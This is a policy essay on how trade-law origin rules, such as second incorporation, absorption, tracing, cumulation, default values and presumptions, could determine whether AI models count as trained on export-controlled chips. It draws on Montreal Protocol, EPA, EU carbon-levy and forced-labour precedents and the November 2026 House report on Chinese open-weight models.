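US export controls are more lenient than either method in some cases. Under BIS's "second incorporation" principle, a manufacturer that builds a separate foreign-made product into its own can ignore the US components that another company already put in it. Read literally, the usual calculation in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734* would count those components, because it starts with "each U.S.-origin item incorporated into a foreign-made product".

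According to Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule*, the second incorporation principle had long been an unpublished policy. BIS issued an advisory opinion on it, dated 14 September 2009, after a company asked about avionics containing US parts that a foreign supplier sold to a foreign aircraft manufacturer. BIS declined to decide the case on the limited information it had, but it gave criteria, which Mondaq's *BIS Issues Guidance on Second Incorporation Principle Under De Minimis Rule* describes. The first product must be finished and "discrete", which BIS decides case by case, and its US content still counts until the second incorporation is complete. BIS covered the principle in a 2015 webinar, and DLA Piper (2021) still described it to clients as an important exemption.

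A hypothetical French company makes a $100,000 navigation unit containing $30,000 of controlled US parts. At 30%, the unit exceeds the usual 25% allowance, so shipping it to a Brazilian aircraft factory may require a US licence. After the factory installs it, the aircraft maker can leave the $30,000 out of its own calculation, but it must still count any US parts it buys and installs directly.

Absorption depends on whether the first product was under the limit, while second incorporation depends on whether that product is finished and separate. Applied to the two chains, second incorporation would give 20% for the first model and 0% for the second. Even a base model trained entirely on controlled chips would add no controlled content to a later model, so a developer could bring the figure to zero by selling the base to another company for a day of fine-tuning. The January 2025 rule on model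 weights avoided this by keeping later versions of a covered model within its scope.

A developer would also struggle to show that fine-tuning incorporates the base model as a discrete product. A mechanic can remove the navigation unit from an aircraft, but fine-tuning changes the base model's weights. A removable adapter fits the principle better, although the discrete product is then the base model, which the customer receives unchanged.

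The principle is more useful for deciding where taint should end. A coalition could exempt products that do not contain a model's weights, such as a car designed with a tainted model's help. It should not exempt every product that does contain them, because a seller could then import a tainted model by loading it onto a cheap computer.

### Long chains

Each method becomes less accurate as companies train new versions from old ones. Under absorption, the count of controlled compute returns to zero whenever a model passes the test, so controlled compute can build up across versions without ever appearing in the calculation.

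In the hypothetical table below, the base model has 24% controlled compute. Each later version uses as much controlled compute as possible while keeping its reported share under absorption at 24%. Each new version doubles the total compute in one chain and increases it by a third in the other.

| Hypothetical version | Share reported under absorption | Actual share if each version doubles the total | Actual share if each version adds a third |
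|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Second | 24% | 36% | 42% |
| Third | 24% | 42% | 56% |
| Fourth | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| Fifth | 24% | 47% | 73% |

If the chains continued, the actual shares would approach 48% and 96%. Smaller stages give a worse result because each one can reset the count. When a new stage makes up only a quarter of the total, a developer can run 96% of that stage on controlled chips and still report 24% for the total.

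A developer can save a copy of its weights at any point and call it a finished model, so it could create these steps on paper. NAFTA had a rule for a similar problem in manufacturing. A company could absorb a part it had made itself, but if that part contained another of the company's own parts and both had to meet a content requirement, it could not absorb both. A taint rule could go further and treat all training by one developer and its affiliates as a single stage. Unrelated companies could still pass a model back and forth, though they would have to trust each other with the weights.

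Tracing has the opposite weakness, because controlled training can be diluted. If a base model took 10 units of compute, all on controlled chips, another 30 units on uncontrolled chips would reduce the controlled share of its successor's compute to 25%. The successor's total would be four times the base's, which is about a year's growth in the largest training runs at Epoch AI's lower estimate. The successor would pass even though every version of it started from the controlled run.

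This may be less of a problem than it seems. A developer with 30 clean units could have trained a fairly similar model from random weights, so the controlled base saved it perhaps a quarter of the work. The argument is weaker if the clean training was mostly a kind that only works on a good base, such as reinforcement learning.

### Thousands of descendants

Popular base models with public weights can have thousands of fine-tuned versions. A hypothetical base of 10 units might have 5,000 versions, each adding 0.01 units of clean training. If 2.4 of the base's units are controlled, all 5,000 versions pass under both methods. If an audit later finds that the correct figure is 2.6, all 5,000 become tainted under both methods, because adding 0.01 clean units barely dilutes the controlled share.

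The origin of a lightly fine-tuned model therefore depends almost entirely on the origin of its base model. Requiring 5,000 small developers to trace the same base's compute would waste effort. Officials could publish an origin finding for each widely used base model and apply it to any version that adds less than, for example, 1% to the base's compute. They would need a transition period for developers that relied on a published finding that turned out to be wrong.

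Tracing also counts the same work many times. If the base has 3 controlled units, 5,000 descendants have 15,000 in total, although the chips performed only 3. This is correct when officials judge each model separately, because each one benefited from the base. But a limit on a developer's total controlled compute in a year should count the base once, in the year the developer trained it.

Merged models need a similar correction. Suppose two companies each add 1 clean unit to that 10-unit base, and a third company averages the weights of the two resulting models. The shared base should be counted once because it was trained only once. The share is then 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, which is within the hypothetical limit. Counting the base twice would give 6 ÷ 22, or 27%, and wrongly put the merged model over the limit.

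Distillation is harder because a student model learns from its teacher's answers but receives none of its weights. Absorption works better than tracing here. Officials could test the teacher first and, if it was tainted, treat all the compute used to generate its answers as controlled, regardless of which chips were used. If a hypothetical student took 10 clean units to train and a tainted teacher took 5 units to generate the training data, the student's controlled share would be 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Officials would not have to divide the teacher's own training compute among its students. The weakness is that a few good answers can improve a student a lot, as in the s1 experiment, while adding very little to the compute total.

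### One run in many places

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, so developers usually put them close together with very fast connections. Distributed training reduces how often the chips communicate and how much they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which anyone with suitable hardware could take part over the internet. Participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips each. A round of training worked as follows:

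1. Each participant started with an identical copy of the weights and its own portion of the data.
2. It trained for 30 steps without contacting the others, which took about 20 minutes.
3. It calculated how its weights had changed, kept only the largest changes, rounded them heavily and uploaded them. This made the upload more than 146 times smaller.
4. An automated validator scored the uploads, partly by testing whether they reduced the model's error, and chose up to 20.
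5. Every participant downloaded the chosen changes, averaged them and updated its copy, so that all of them had the same weights again.

Communication took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called their training run the largest of its kind. The model scored close to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text.

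*Agora* (2026), a paper from Pluralis Research, describes a training run that divided the work differently. Contributors to the run mostly used consumer graphics chips that could not hold a large model, so each contributor handled only some of the model's layers and passed the results on. The run lasted 40 days and was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Participants |
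|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Up to 14 sites at once, approved in advance |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Up to 20 a round, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 |

The operation counts come from the standard formula. Training Covenant-72B took about a seventh as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3, and less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Volunteers on the internet are therefore a long way from training a frontier model. But a large company could use similar methods to link its own large data centres in several countries.

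Ordinary origin rules work poorly when participants in several countries train a model together. Officials would look for the last country where substantial transformation took place, but each round of training ends with every participant making the same update on its own computers, so the finished weights appear in all those countries at once. Officials could instead choose the country where the most training took place. If a hypothetical developer did 40% of the training in country A, 35% in B and 25% in C, the model would come from A, but moving three percentage points of the work from A to B would change its origin to B.

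A compute share is easier to apply, because officials can add up the work without naming a single place. Each round of Covenant-72B's training used uploads from 16.9 participants on average. If all had done equal work and one had used controlled chips throughout, the controlled share would have been about 6%. With four such participants it would have been about 24%, and with five about 30%. The calculation should leave out uploads that the validator rejected. An average of 24.4 participants were active in each round, so the validator set aside about three uploads in ten. Counting these would let an organiser lower the controlled share by adding work on other chips that never went into the model.

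### Training in other countries' data centres

Chinese companies train models abroad, where they can rent chips that are hard to buy at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips and take it home. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres targets this kind of arrangement.

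A government could base such a model's status on the location of the chips, the nationality of whoever controls the developer, or the legal status of the chips. The hypothetical cases below show how often these criteria give different answers.

| Hypothetical case | Location of the chips | Control of the developer | Status of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company rents unrestricted chips in Malaysia | Malaysian | Chinese | Not tainted |
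| Chinese company rents smuggled chips in Malaysia | Malaysian | Chinese | Tainted |
| Malaysian company uses smuggled chips in Malaysia | Malaysian | Malaysian | Tainted |
| US company trains on unrestricted chips in Malaysia and Norway | Whichever did more | American | Not tainted |
| Volunteers in ten countries train together, 6% on controlled chips | No clear answer | Perhaps the organiser's country | Not tainted under a 25% limit |

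Location is the easiest of these for officials to check, since a large data centre is difficult to hide and uses a lot of electricity. It is also the easiest for a developer to change. The first three models are all Malaysian by location, so a coalition that used location would have to admit or exclude them together.

A test based on who controls the developer is harder to evade by renting computers abroad, and it suits a government worried about who will benefit from the model. BIS used this test in the November 2026 rule. But a developer can set up a company in another country and hide who owns it. The test would also not cover the Malaysian company with smuggled chips.

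Only the status of the chips separates the smuggled clusters from the lawful ones, so a taint rule should use it. That status depends partly on the other two. A chip in Malaysia may be unrestricted when a Malaysian company uses it and restricted when a Chinese company does. The coalition's list of controlled chips would therefore have to specify users and places as well as chip models, and the status of a rack could change within a day if its user changed.

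### Mixed chips and separate accounts

Many factories mix interchangeable materials from several countries. A hypothetical Mexican mill stores 600 tonnes of North American corn and 400 tonnes of imported corn in one silo. Nobody can tell the grains apart, and building a second silo would be expensive. The USMCA and the EU–UK agreement let companies track the origin of such materials in their accounts instead of storing them separately. No more flour may qualify than if the mill had used two silos, so the mill can treat flour from up to 600 tonnes of corn as North American, whichever grains went into it.

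An AI developer would welcome this method. Suppose it has 12,000 unrestricted chips and 8,000 controlled ones, all equally fast, and uses the whole cluster to train two models of the same size, one for its home market and one for export to the coalition.

| Method | Controlled share of the hypothetical home model | Controlled share of the hypothetical export model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 40% | 40% |
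| Separate accounts, chosen by the developer | 80% | 0% |
| Cluster average | 40% | 40% |

Separate accounts would make the export model free of controlled chips on paper. This kind of accounting is acceptable for corn, because the agreement is meant to encourage purchases of North American corn and the mill has bought the same amount either way. It would not suit a coalition that wants to keep developers from benefiting from controlled chips in the models they sell to it. The EU rejected the same kind of bookkeeping for Russian crude.

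Chips are also easier to trace than corn, which makes the method less necessary. Each chip has a serial number, and the software that runs a cluster normally assigns jobs to particular machines, so a developer can record which chips trained which model. A taint rule should use those records where they exist and the cluster average otherwise. If developers could choose, they would use the average for models trained mostly on controlled chips and the records for the others.

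Officials can calculate from the records that 40% of the work was done on controlled chips, but they can't divide the weights the same way. Within a single run, the developer combines results from all the chips at each update, so every number in the finished file depends on both controlled and uncontrolled chips. The developer therefore has no uncontrolled 60% of the model to sell separately.

### Cumulation inside an agreement

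A coalition could also favour models trained in its member countries. Trade agreements do this for goods through cumulation, though their provisions differ, and WCO (2024) studies them in detail. Under the narrower form, which works like absorption, a producer can count a part from another member only if the part already qualifies as originating. Under "full" cumulation, which is closer to tracing, the producer can count any work done in a member country, even on a part that did not qualify.

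A hypothetical coalition gives faster approval to models with at least 60% of their compute done in member countries. One company trains a base model with 10 units of compute, half in member A and half outside the coalition. A second company trains it further with 10 units in member B. Under narrow cumulation, the base model fails the 60% test, so none of its compute counts. The finished model's share is then 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, and it does not qualify. Full cumulation also counts the 5 units from A, which raises the share to 75%. If the second company had trained outside the coalition, the share under full cumulation would have been 25%.

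Developers would therefore have a reason to keep later stages in member countries, and data centre companies would have a reason to build there. The study of NAFTA's effect on Mexican imports suggests that companies respond to such incentives. Other countries might also want to join so that their data centres would count. Full cumulation would do more for a member with few chips, because that member could contribute a small stage to a model that other members had helped to train.

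A model should benefit from cumulation only after it has passed the taint test. Cumulation is based on where the training took place, so without that test, a cluster of smuggled chips in a member country would help a model qualify. Cumulation would also make members depend on each other's inspectors. A developer could choose the member with the weakest checks, train there on controlled chips, and sell the model throughout the coalition as if every member had approved the work.

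## Proof, default values and presumptions when the product shows no trace

Any rule about controlled chips needs evidence of which chips were used to train a model, but a government can't reliably tell this from the finished weights, even if it has the complete file. The rule must therefore specify who has to prove what, how strong the proof must be, and what officials should assume if nobody offers any. Governments have dealt with this problem before, for goods made with chemicals that had evaporated before the goods reached a port.

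### The Montreal Protocol's unused clause

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators of that period contained CFCs. Factories also washed circuit boards in CFCs, which released the chemicals into the air but usually left none in the finished boards.

The treaty treated products containing the chemicals differently from products only made with them. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties and to draw up a list of products containing them. For products "produced with, but not containing" the chemicals, paragraph 4 only required the parties to determine within five years whether a ban or restriction was feasible. If it was, they would list the products in an annex, and every party that had not objected would have a year to impose the ban or restriction. A proposal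 in UNEP's *Final Report* on an early working group session would have replaced the feasibility study with an outright prohibition, but the parties kept the study.

The list of products containing the chemicals was manageable, with six categories that included vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers, according to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Goods made with the chemicals but not containing them ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food. Negotiators also had to decide which group some products belonged to. In a 1990 draft list, they counted rigid insulating foam as containing CFCs, and the flexible foam in cushions as only made with them.

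At the same meeting in Nairobi, the working group found no specific conflict between paragraph 4 and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, but thought that putting the paragraph into practice might raise problems. UNEP's *Report Of The Fifth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1990) also records a remark, which was not one of the group's conclusions, that such restrictions "might be hard to justify" if officials could not easily tell which products were made with the chemicals. On this view, weak evidence is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because a government that cannot identify those products will end up blocking others too.

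A subgroup in Nairobi also decided that the restrictions would not cover equipment shipped without its refrigerant, since covering it would have required a change to the treaty. Similarly, a ban on products containing tainted models could fail to cover a robot that arrives with no model installed and downloads the weights afterwards.

The parties' technology and economics panel reported on paragraph 4 in 1993. Its co-chair, Stephen Andersen, gave the reasons at a meeting in Geneva, which UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993) summarises:

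- Many products kept no trace of the chemicals.
- Others kept traces that laboratories could detect only with great difficulty, preferably by gas chromatography, which separates a sample into its components. Using it on imports would cause many administrative, technical and regulatory problems.
- Countries might finish phasing out the chemicals before any detection system was working.
- Almost all countries with the potential to export such goods had already ratified the treaty.

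In Bangkok that November, Andersen added that further restrictions would not give the remaining non-parties any more encouragement to join, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). The parties accepted the advice, and UNEP's *Decision V/17* concludes that a ban or restriction is "not feasible" at this stage and asks the panel to review the question regularly.

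Nothing came of the reviews in the next few years. In 1997 the OECD described the measure as something the parties could still activate but probably would not. That year the parties agreed to restrict trade with non-parties in methyl bromide, a pesticide, but did not even provide for a study of products made with it. The OECD considered the pesticide's use in production practically impossible to verify. Every UN member state has since joined the Protocol, so the original clause no longer applies to anyone.

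This is the closest precedent for a taint rule, and it is discouraging. But only the first of the panel's reasons applies fully to AI, where officials have no equivalent of gas chromatography. The panel was considering an enormous range of cheap goods, each made with a tiny amount of chemical. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, counted at most 100 existing models above 10^24 operations, so checking each one is realistic. Controlled chips, unlike the chemicals, are not about to be phased out. And while nearly every relevant exporter had joined the Protocol by 1993, a coalition would want a taint rule because some important developers were outside it.

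### American labels and taxes

The United States regulated the same traceless goods by relying on records instead of chemical tests. From May 1993, companies had to put a warning label on products manufactured with the most damaging ozone-depleting chemicals, even if none remained in the product. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance, *Labeling of Products Containing or Made With ODS*, makes the importer liable for the labels on foreign goods. The importer needs a "reasonable belief" that the labels are accurate. It can form that belief by investigating at least one step back in the manufacturing process, or by having the supplier state in a contract whether it used the chemicals.

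A manufacturer that buys a component with a CFC warning label does not have to pass the warning on. If a company glues a cushion to a seat with a CFC adhesive, it must label the seat, but a carmaker that buys the seat does not have to label the car. Wholly owned subsidiaries must pass the warning to each other, and the EPA warned that it might look unfavourably on a parent that sold a small stake in a subsidiary to avoid this. AI developers could avoid declaring earlier training in the same way if a declaration covered only the latest round.

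Starting in 1990, Congress also taxed these imports. The tax on a product equaled the tax its manufacturer would have paid on the chemicals if it had bought them in the United States. Treasury regulations gave importers three ways to calculate it. Under the exact method, the importer used the actual weight of the chemicals, supported by reliable records. Without those records, it used the weight listed in an official table for that kind of product. If the table had no weight for the product, the importer paid 1% of the product's value.

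Suppose a company imported 1,000 devices in 1995, each worth $400 and washed in CFC-113. The tax on that chemical was $4.28 a pound. The weights below are hypothetical.

| Method | Basis | Tax on the hypothetical shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Supplier's records show 0.02 pounds per device | $86 |
| Table | Official table gives 0.05 pounds per device | $214 |
| Value | 1% of $400,000 | $4,000 |

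Officials did not need to find any CFC-113 in the devices. A supplier that used little of it had a reason to keep records, and an importer with no records still owed a definite sum. The weakness is that a supplier that used more than the table amount had a reason not to disclose it, since the table would understate its tax.

### How harsh a default can be

Trade law limits what a government may assume about an importer that provides no information. In 1986 Congress taxed imported substances made from certain chemicals, to help pay for the Superfund toxic-waste cleanup programme. The tax equalled what a US producer would have paid in tax on those chemicals. If an importer did not supply enough information to calculate it, the law set a penalty rate of 5% of the substance's value. The Treasury could instead calculate the tax as if the producer had used the "predominant method of production"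 for that substance.

Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community challenged the tax, and a GATT panel ruled on it in 1987. The panel accepted the basic tax but found that the 5% penalty would break the rule against taxing imports more heavily than domestic goods, because the penalty was based on the substance's value, not on the chemicals used to make it. However, the panel did not find the law itself in violation, since the Treasury could use the predominant method and might never need to charge the penalty.

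The ruling suggests that a default is easier to defend if it estimates what probably happened. It is only loosely relevant to a ban on AI models because it concerned a tax on goods. A government defending a ban would also probably rely on the exceptions for safety or security. But the ruling still gives a coalition a sensible way to choose its assumptions. If most developers in a country train on unrestricted chips, assuming that every undeclared model from there is fully tainted would resemble the 5% penalty more than the predominant method.

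The EU's carbon border levy shows how a default can also encourage disclosure. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods have had to account for the greenhouse gases that factories emitted in making them. A tonne of steel from a clean furnace may be identical to one from a dirty furnace. An importer can use the factory's actual emissions, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or a default value for the product and its country of origin. If the EU has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product.

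The EU adds a mark-up to the default values for most goods, of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. If the default for a steel product were 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, an importer without verified data would have to account for 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 tonnes from 2028. The gradual increase gives factories time to set up their records and makes importing without verified data more expensive over time.

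A mark-up also helps with the weakness in the American table. Suppose a coalition charged a levy on AI models in proportion to their compute share, and five developers in one country had shares of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The average is 30%. If that were the default, the first three would declare their real shares and the other two would stay silent, though their average is 60%. If officials marked the default up to 60%, the developer at 50% would declare too, and only the one at 70% would stay silent. The example assumes that proof costs nothing. In practice some developers with low shares would stay silent because the paperwork cost more than the levy.

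### The forced-labour presumption

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act's presumption about goods from Xinjiang is harsher, because it does not allow a default percentage. To overcome it, an importer must comply with official guidance, answer customs officials' questions fully, and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour took place. Alternatively, the importer can show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, so the presumption never applied. Importers generally prefer the second option, since tracing cotton to a farm in Texas is easier than proving how a factory in Xinjiang treated its workers.

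Between June 2022 and August 2025, US customs stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion under the law, and refused entry to more than 10,000 of them. A government can therefore enforce a presumption on a large scale without finding any physical trace of the violation, though these figures do not measure how often the presumption was correct. A refused shipment may have involved forced labour, or its importer may have been unable to get records from a supplier's supplier.

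An AI developer could also show that it used no controlled chips, or show what share of the work they did and that this share was below the limit. The first option is simpler but requires proving a negative, because complete records for one data centre without controlled chips do not rule out that the developer also used another data centre that it did not disclose.

### A signed compute declaration

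The first step in an AI version would be a declaration that the developer signs when it sells or publishes a model. It would need to contain:

- a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that a program calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters the file
- the fingerprint of the base model, if the developer started from one, and of any teacher model
- the number of operations in each stage that the rule counts, including synthetic data
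- the type, serial numbers and legal status of the chips, with the places and dates of their use
- the name of a person or company that accepts liability for false statements.

The fingerprint prevents a seller from attaching a clean model's declaration to another model. It also means that each fine-tuned or quantized version needs a new declaration, though this can be short if it refers to the base model's. A company would sign only for its own training, and officials could follow the references back to the first run. Tracing only one step back, as the EPA does, would miss a tainted base model that two companies had fine-tuned in turn.

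A signature identifies who made a claim but doesn't show that the claim is true. Technical methods of verifying training hardware could eventually provide independent evidence, but until they are reliable, a declaration's credibility depends on the records and penalties behind it. Penalties are hard to enforce against foreign developers that have no staff or assets in the coalition. The EPA addressed this problem by holding the importer liable, and a coalition could similarly require a local company to sign the declaration alongside the developer.

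### Defaults for models without a declaration

A default share has a different effect under a ban than under a tax. If a coalition excludes models with a compute share above 10%, a default of 30% and a default of 100% both exclude a completely undeclared model. The size of the default matters when a developer can document some stages but not others, which would be common among companies that build on someone else's base model.

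Suppose a hypothetical model took 100 units of compute. The company selling it did 60 of them and can prove that it used only unrestricted chips. The other 40 went into a base model whose developer published no declaration. Officials could apply a default to those 40 units alone, and vary it according to where the base model's developer did the training:

| Where the base model's training took place | Hypothetical default for the base | Compute share of the finished model | Result with a 10% limit |
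|---|---|---|---|
| Member state that inspects its data centres | 5% | 2% | Passes |
| Non-member with a usable estimate of 30% | 33%, including a mark-up of a tenth | 13.2% | Tainted |
| Non-member with no usable estimate, or place unknown | 100% | 40% | Tainted |

Officials could base the estimate for a non-member on its stock of chips. If a country has computing equal to 200,000 H100s, and officials believe that controlled chips supply 60,000 of that, the average share is 30%. But if one company holds all the controlled chips, a 30% default is far too low for its models and too high for everyone else's. Intelligence about smuggled chips is also uncertain, and if officials are unwilling to publish it, a developer would find the default hard to challenge.

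A higher default for non-members is reasonable to the extent that officials know less about training there, but it would still penalise a lawful developer for its government's decision not to join. Paragraph 8 of UNEP's text of the Montreal Protocol allows imports from a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that the non-party fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to show this. A coalition could likewise reduce this unfairness by giving the member default to any state that opened its data centres to inspection, whether or not it joined. Without such an option, the higher default would work mainly as pressure to join, and the coalition would find it harder to present the rule as a safety measure.

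A developer could falsely claim that its base model came from a member state to get the member default of 5% instead of 33%. Officials should therefore require proof of the location before applying the lower figure, and a member that rarely inspected its data centres should lose the lower default.

### Rebutting the default

A developer should be able to replace the default with its actual share. The most useful evidence comes from people who had no reason to help the developer evade the rule. Purchase invoices, export licences and manufacturers' serial numbers can show which chips the developer had, and cloud contracts and bills can show what it rented. The cluster's job logs can connect those chips to a particular run, and weights saved during training can show that the run progressed as logged.

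Each record can be forged, so officials should check whether the records agree with each other. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on 2,000 unrestricted chips for 60 days, with each chip doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or about 4.1×10^24 operations in total. But the model has 100 billion active parameters, and the developer's technical report says it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens), training took about 9×10^24 operations, more than twice what the declared chips would have done in that time.

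The declared chips account for less than half of the training. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so ordinary error probably does not explain a factor of 2.2. Officials could treat the missing 4.9×10^24 operations as undeclared and apply the default to them. With a default of 33%, the model's compute share would be about 18%. The Commission's capacity check for oil refineries works on the same principle. The method is limited here because a dishonest developer could also understate the number of tokens, which cannot be determined from the weights.

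The standard of proof should depend on the claim. The "reasonable belief" that the EPA requires is probably enough for a company that fine-tuned a well-documented base model. A developer claiming that a frontier model from a country known for chip smuggling is clean should have to provide more, such as a report from an independent auditor with access to the original logs. The clear and convincing standard would be hard to meet for any model whose developer had not planned for it, because companies may not keep logs for years. The coalition would have to announce what records it wanted before training started, and use a more lenient test for older models. The EPA exempted products made before its label rule took effect if the manufacturer could show the production date within 24 hours of a request.

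### Who pays for mistakes

Officials will misjudge some models whichever presumption they use. Suppose 100 models arrive without declarations, and 20 of them are tainted. If officials presume that undeclared models are clean, they admit all 20 unless they find evidence against them, which is unlikely if the records are abroad. If they presume taint, they keep out the 20, but the developers of the other 80 must prove their models are clean. If 30 of those developers cannot do so, the coalition excludes more clean models than tainted ones.

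That may be acceptable if a tainted model would do great harm or the exclusion is temporary, but it is hard to justify if the coalition mainly wants to protect its own developers from competition, especially because those developers benefit from every wrongful exclusion.

The cost of proof also weighs more heavily on small developers. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would take 0.4% of the revenue from a model that earns $50 million, but two-thirds of the revenue from one that earns $300,000. The EU's carbon levy exempts anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. The EU expected this to exempt about 90% of importers while still covering about 99% of emissions, because a few large companies do most of the importing.

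AI training is probably concentrated enough for a similar exemption to work. Under the hypothetical rule that exempts models with fewer than 10^23 controlled operations, a model trained with less total compute than that is exempt whichever chips trained it. Officials can count the parameters in a model's file but cannot see how much data the developer used. A model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, more than DeepSeek used for V3, so officials could reasonably exempt most models of that size without asking for records. A model with ten billion parameters would need only 1.7 trillion tokens, so officials would need some evidence of the amount of data.

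### Published models and the House report

Every method described so far depends on an importer who can answer questions or pay, and a model with published weights may not have one. Thousands of people can download the weights directly, and the developer may not know who they are. A company that uses the weights has no sales contract in which to demand a guarantee about the chips, and a developer that earns nothing from the download has little reason to offer that guarantee.

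The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China described this situation in a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November 2026. In the foreword, their chairmen point out that anyone can download such a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The report's first finding is that these models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track.

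Airbnb, one of three companies the House committees examined, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support on US-based infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A customs officer would have found no import transaction.

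A coalition could hold the first commercial user of a published model responsible for its origin declaration. That gives officials someone to contact, but it makes a company liable for errors even though it did not train the model and cannot force a developer such as Alibaba to show its logs. Holding the websites that host the weights responsible would involve fewer companies, but developers could publish them elsewhere. The better approach is to rely on official findings for widely used base models, as with their fine-tuned versions. If the original developer refuses to cooperate, officials could announce a default share that applies from a later date, so that companies have time to switch models.

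### What US officials wanted to know in November 2026

The House committees were interested in more than a model's country of origin. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, lists the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and how companies acquire them. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) had also mentioned how sellers repackage the models. Neither list includes the chips used to train the models.

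Distillation raises the same problem of proof. The committees' report refers to federal findings that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Such evidence presumably comes from the American companies' account records, not from the finished Chinese models. Investigators looking for controlled chips would also do better to start with the sellers' records, which a developer cannot edit.

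*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a standard for where models are sourced from, an AI "bill of materials" (an inventory of a product's components), and a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bill of materials would be a convenient place for a compute declaration, because a company that has to name the base model in its product could attach that model's fingerprint and chip records with little extra effort. The model's name alone is not evidence of which chips were used.

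The Trump administration was considering a simpler measure in the same week. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they used Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the idea as a way to discourage the use of such models without restricting them. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, welcomed the plan.

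Mistakes do less harm under a disclosure rule, since a company that wrongly labels its model as Chinese loses some goodwill but can keep using it. The rule must still define a Chinese model. Airbnb told Reuters that it relied overwhelmingly on "US-origin models" and used a limited number of "China-origin" ones, but neither term has a settled meaning. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, also uses Qwen, but a spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" it. If retraining changes a model's origin, Thomson Reuters might have nothing to disclose, and Cursor could make the same argument about Composer 2. Otherwise, both would have to name a Chinese model, however much training they had added.
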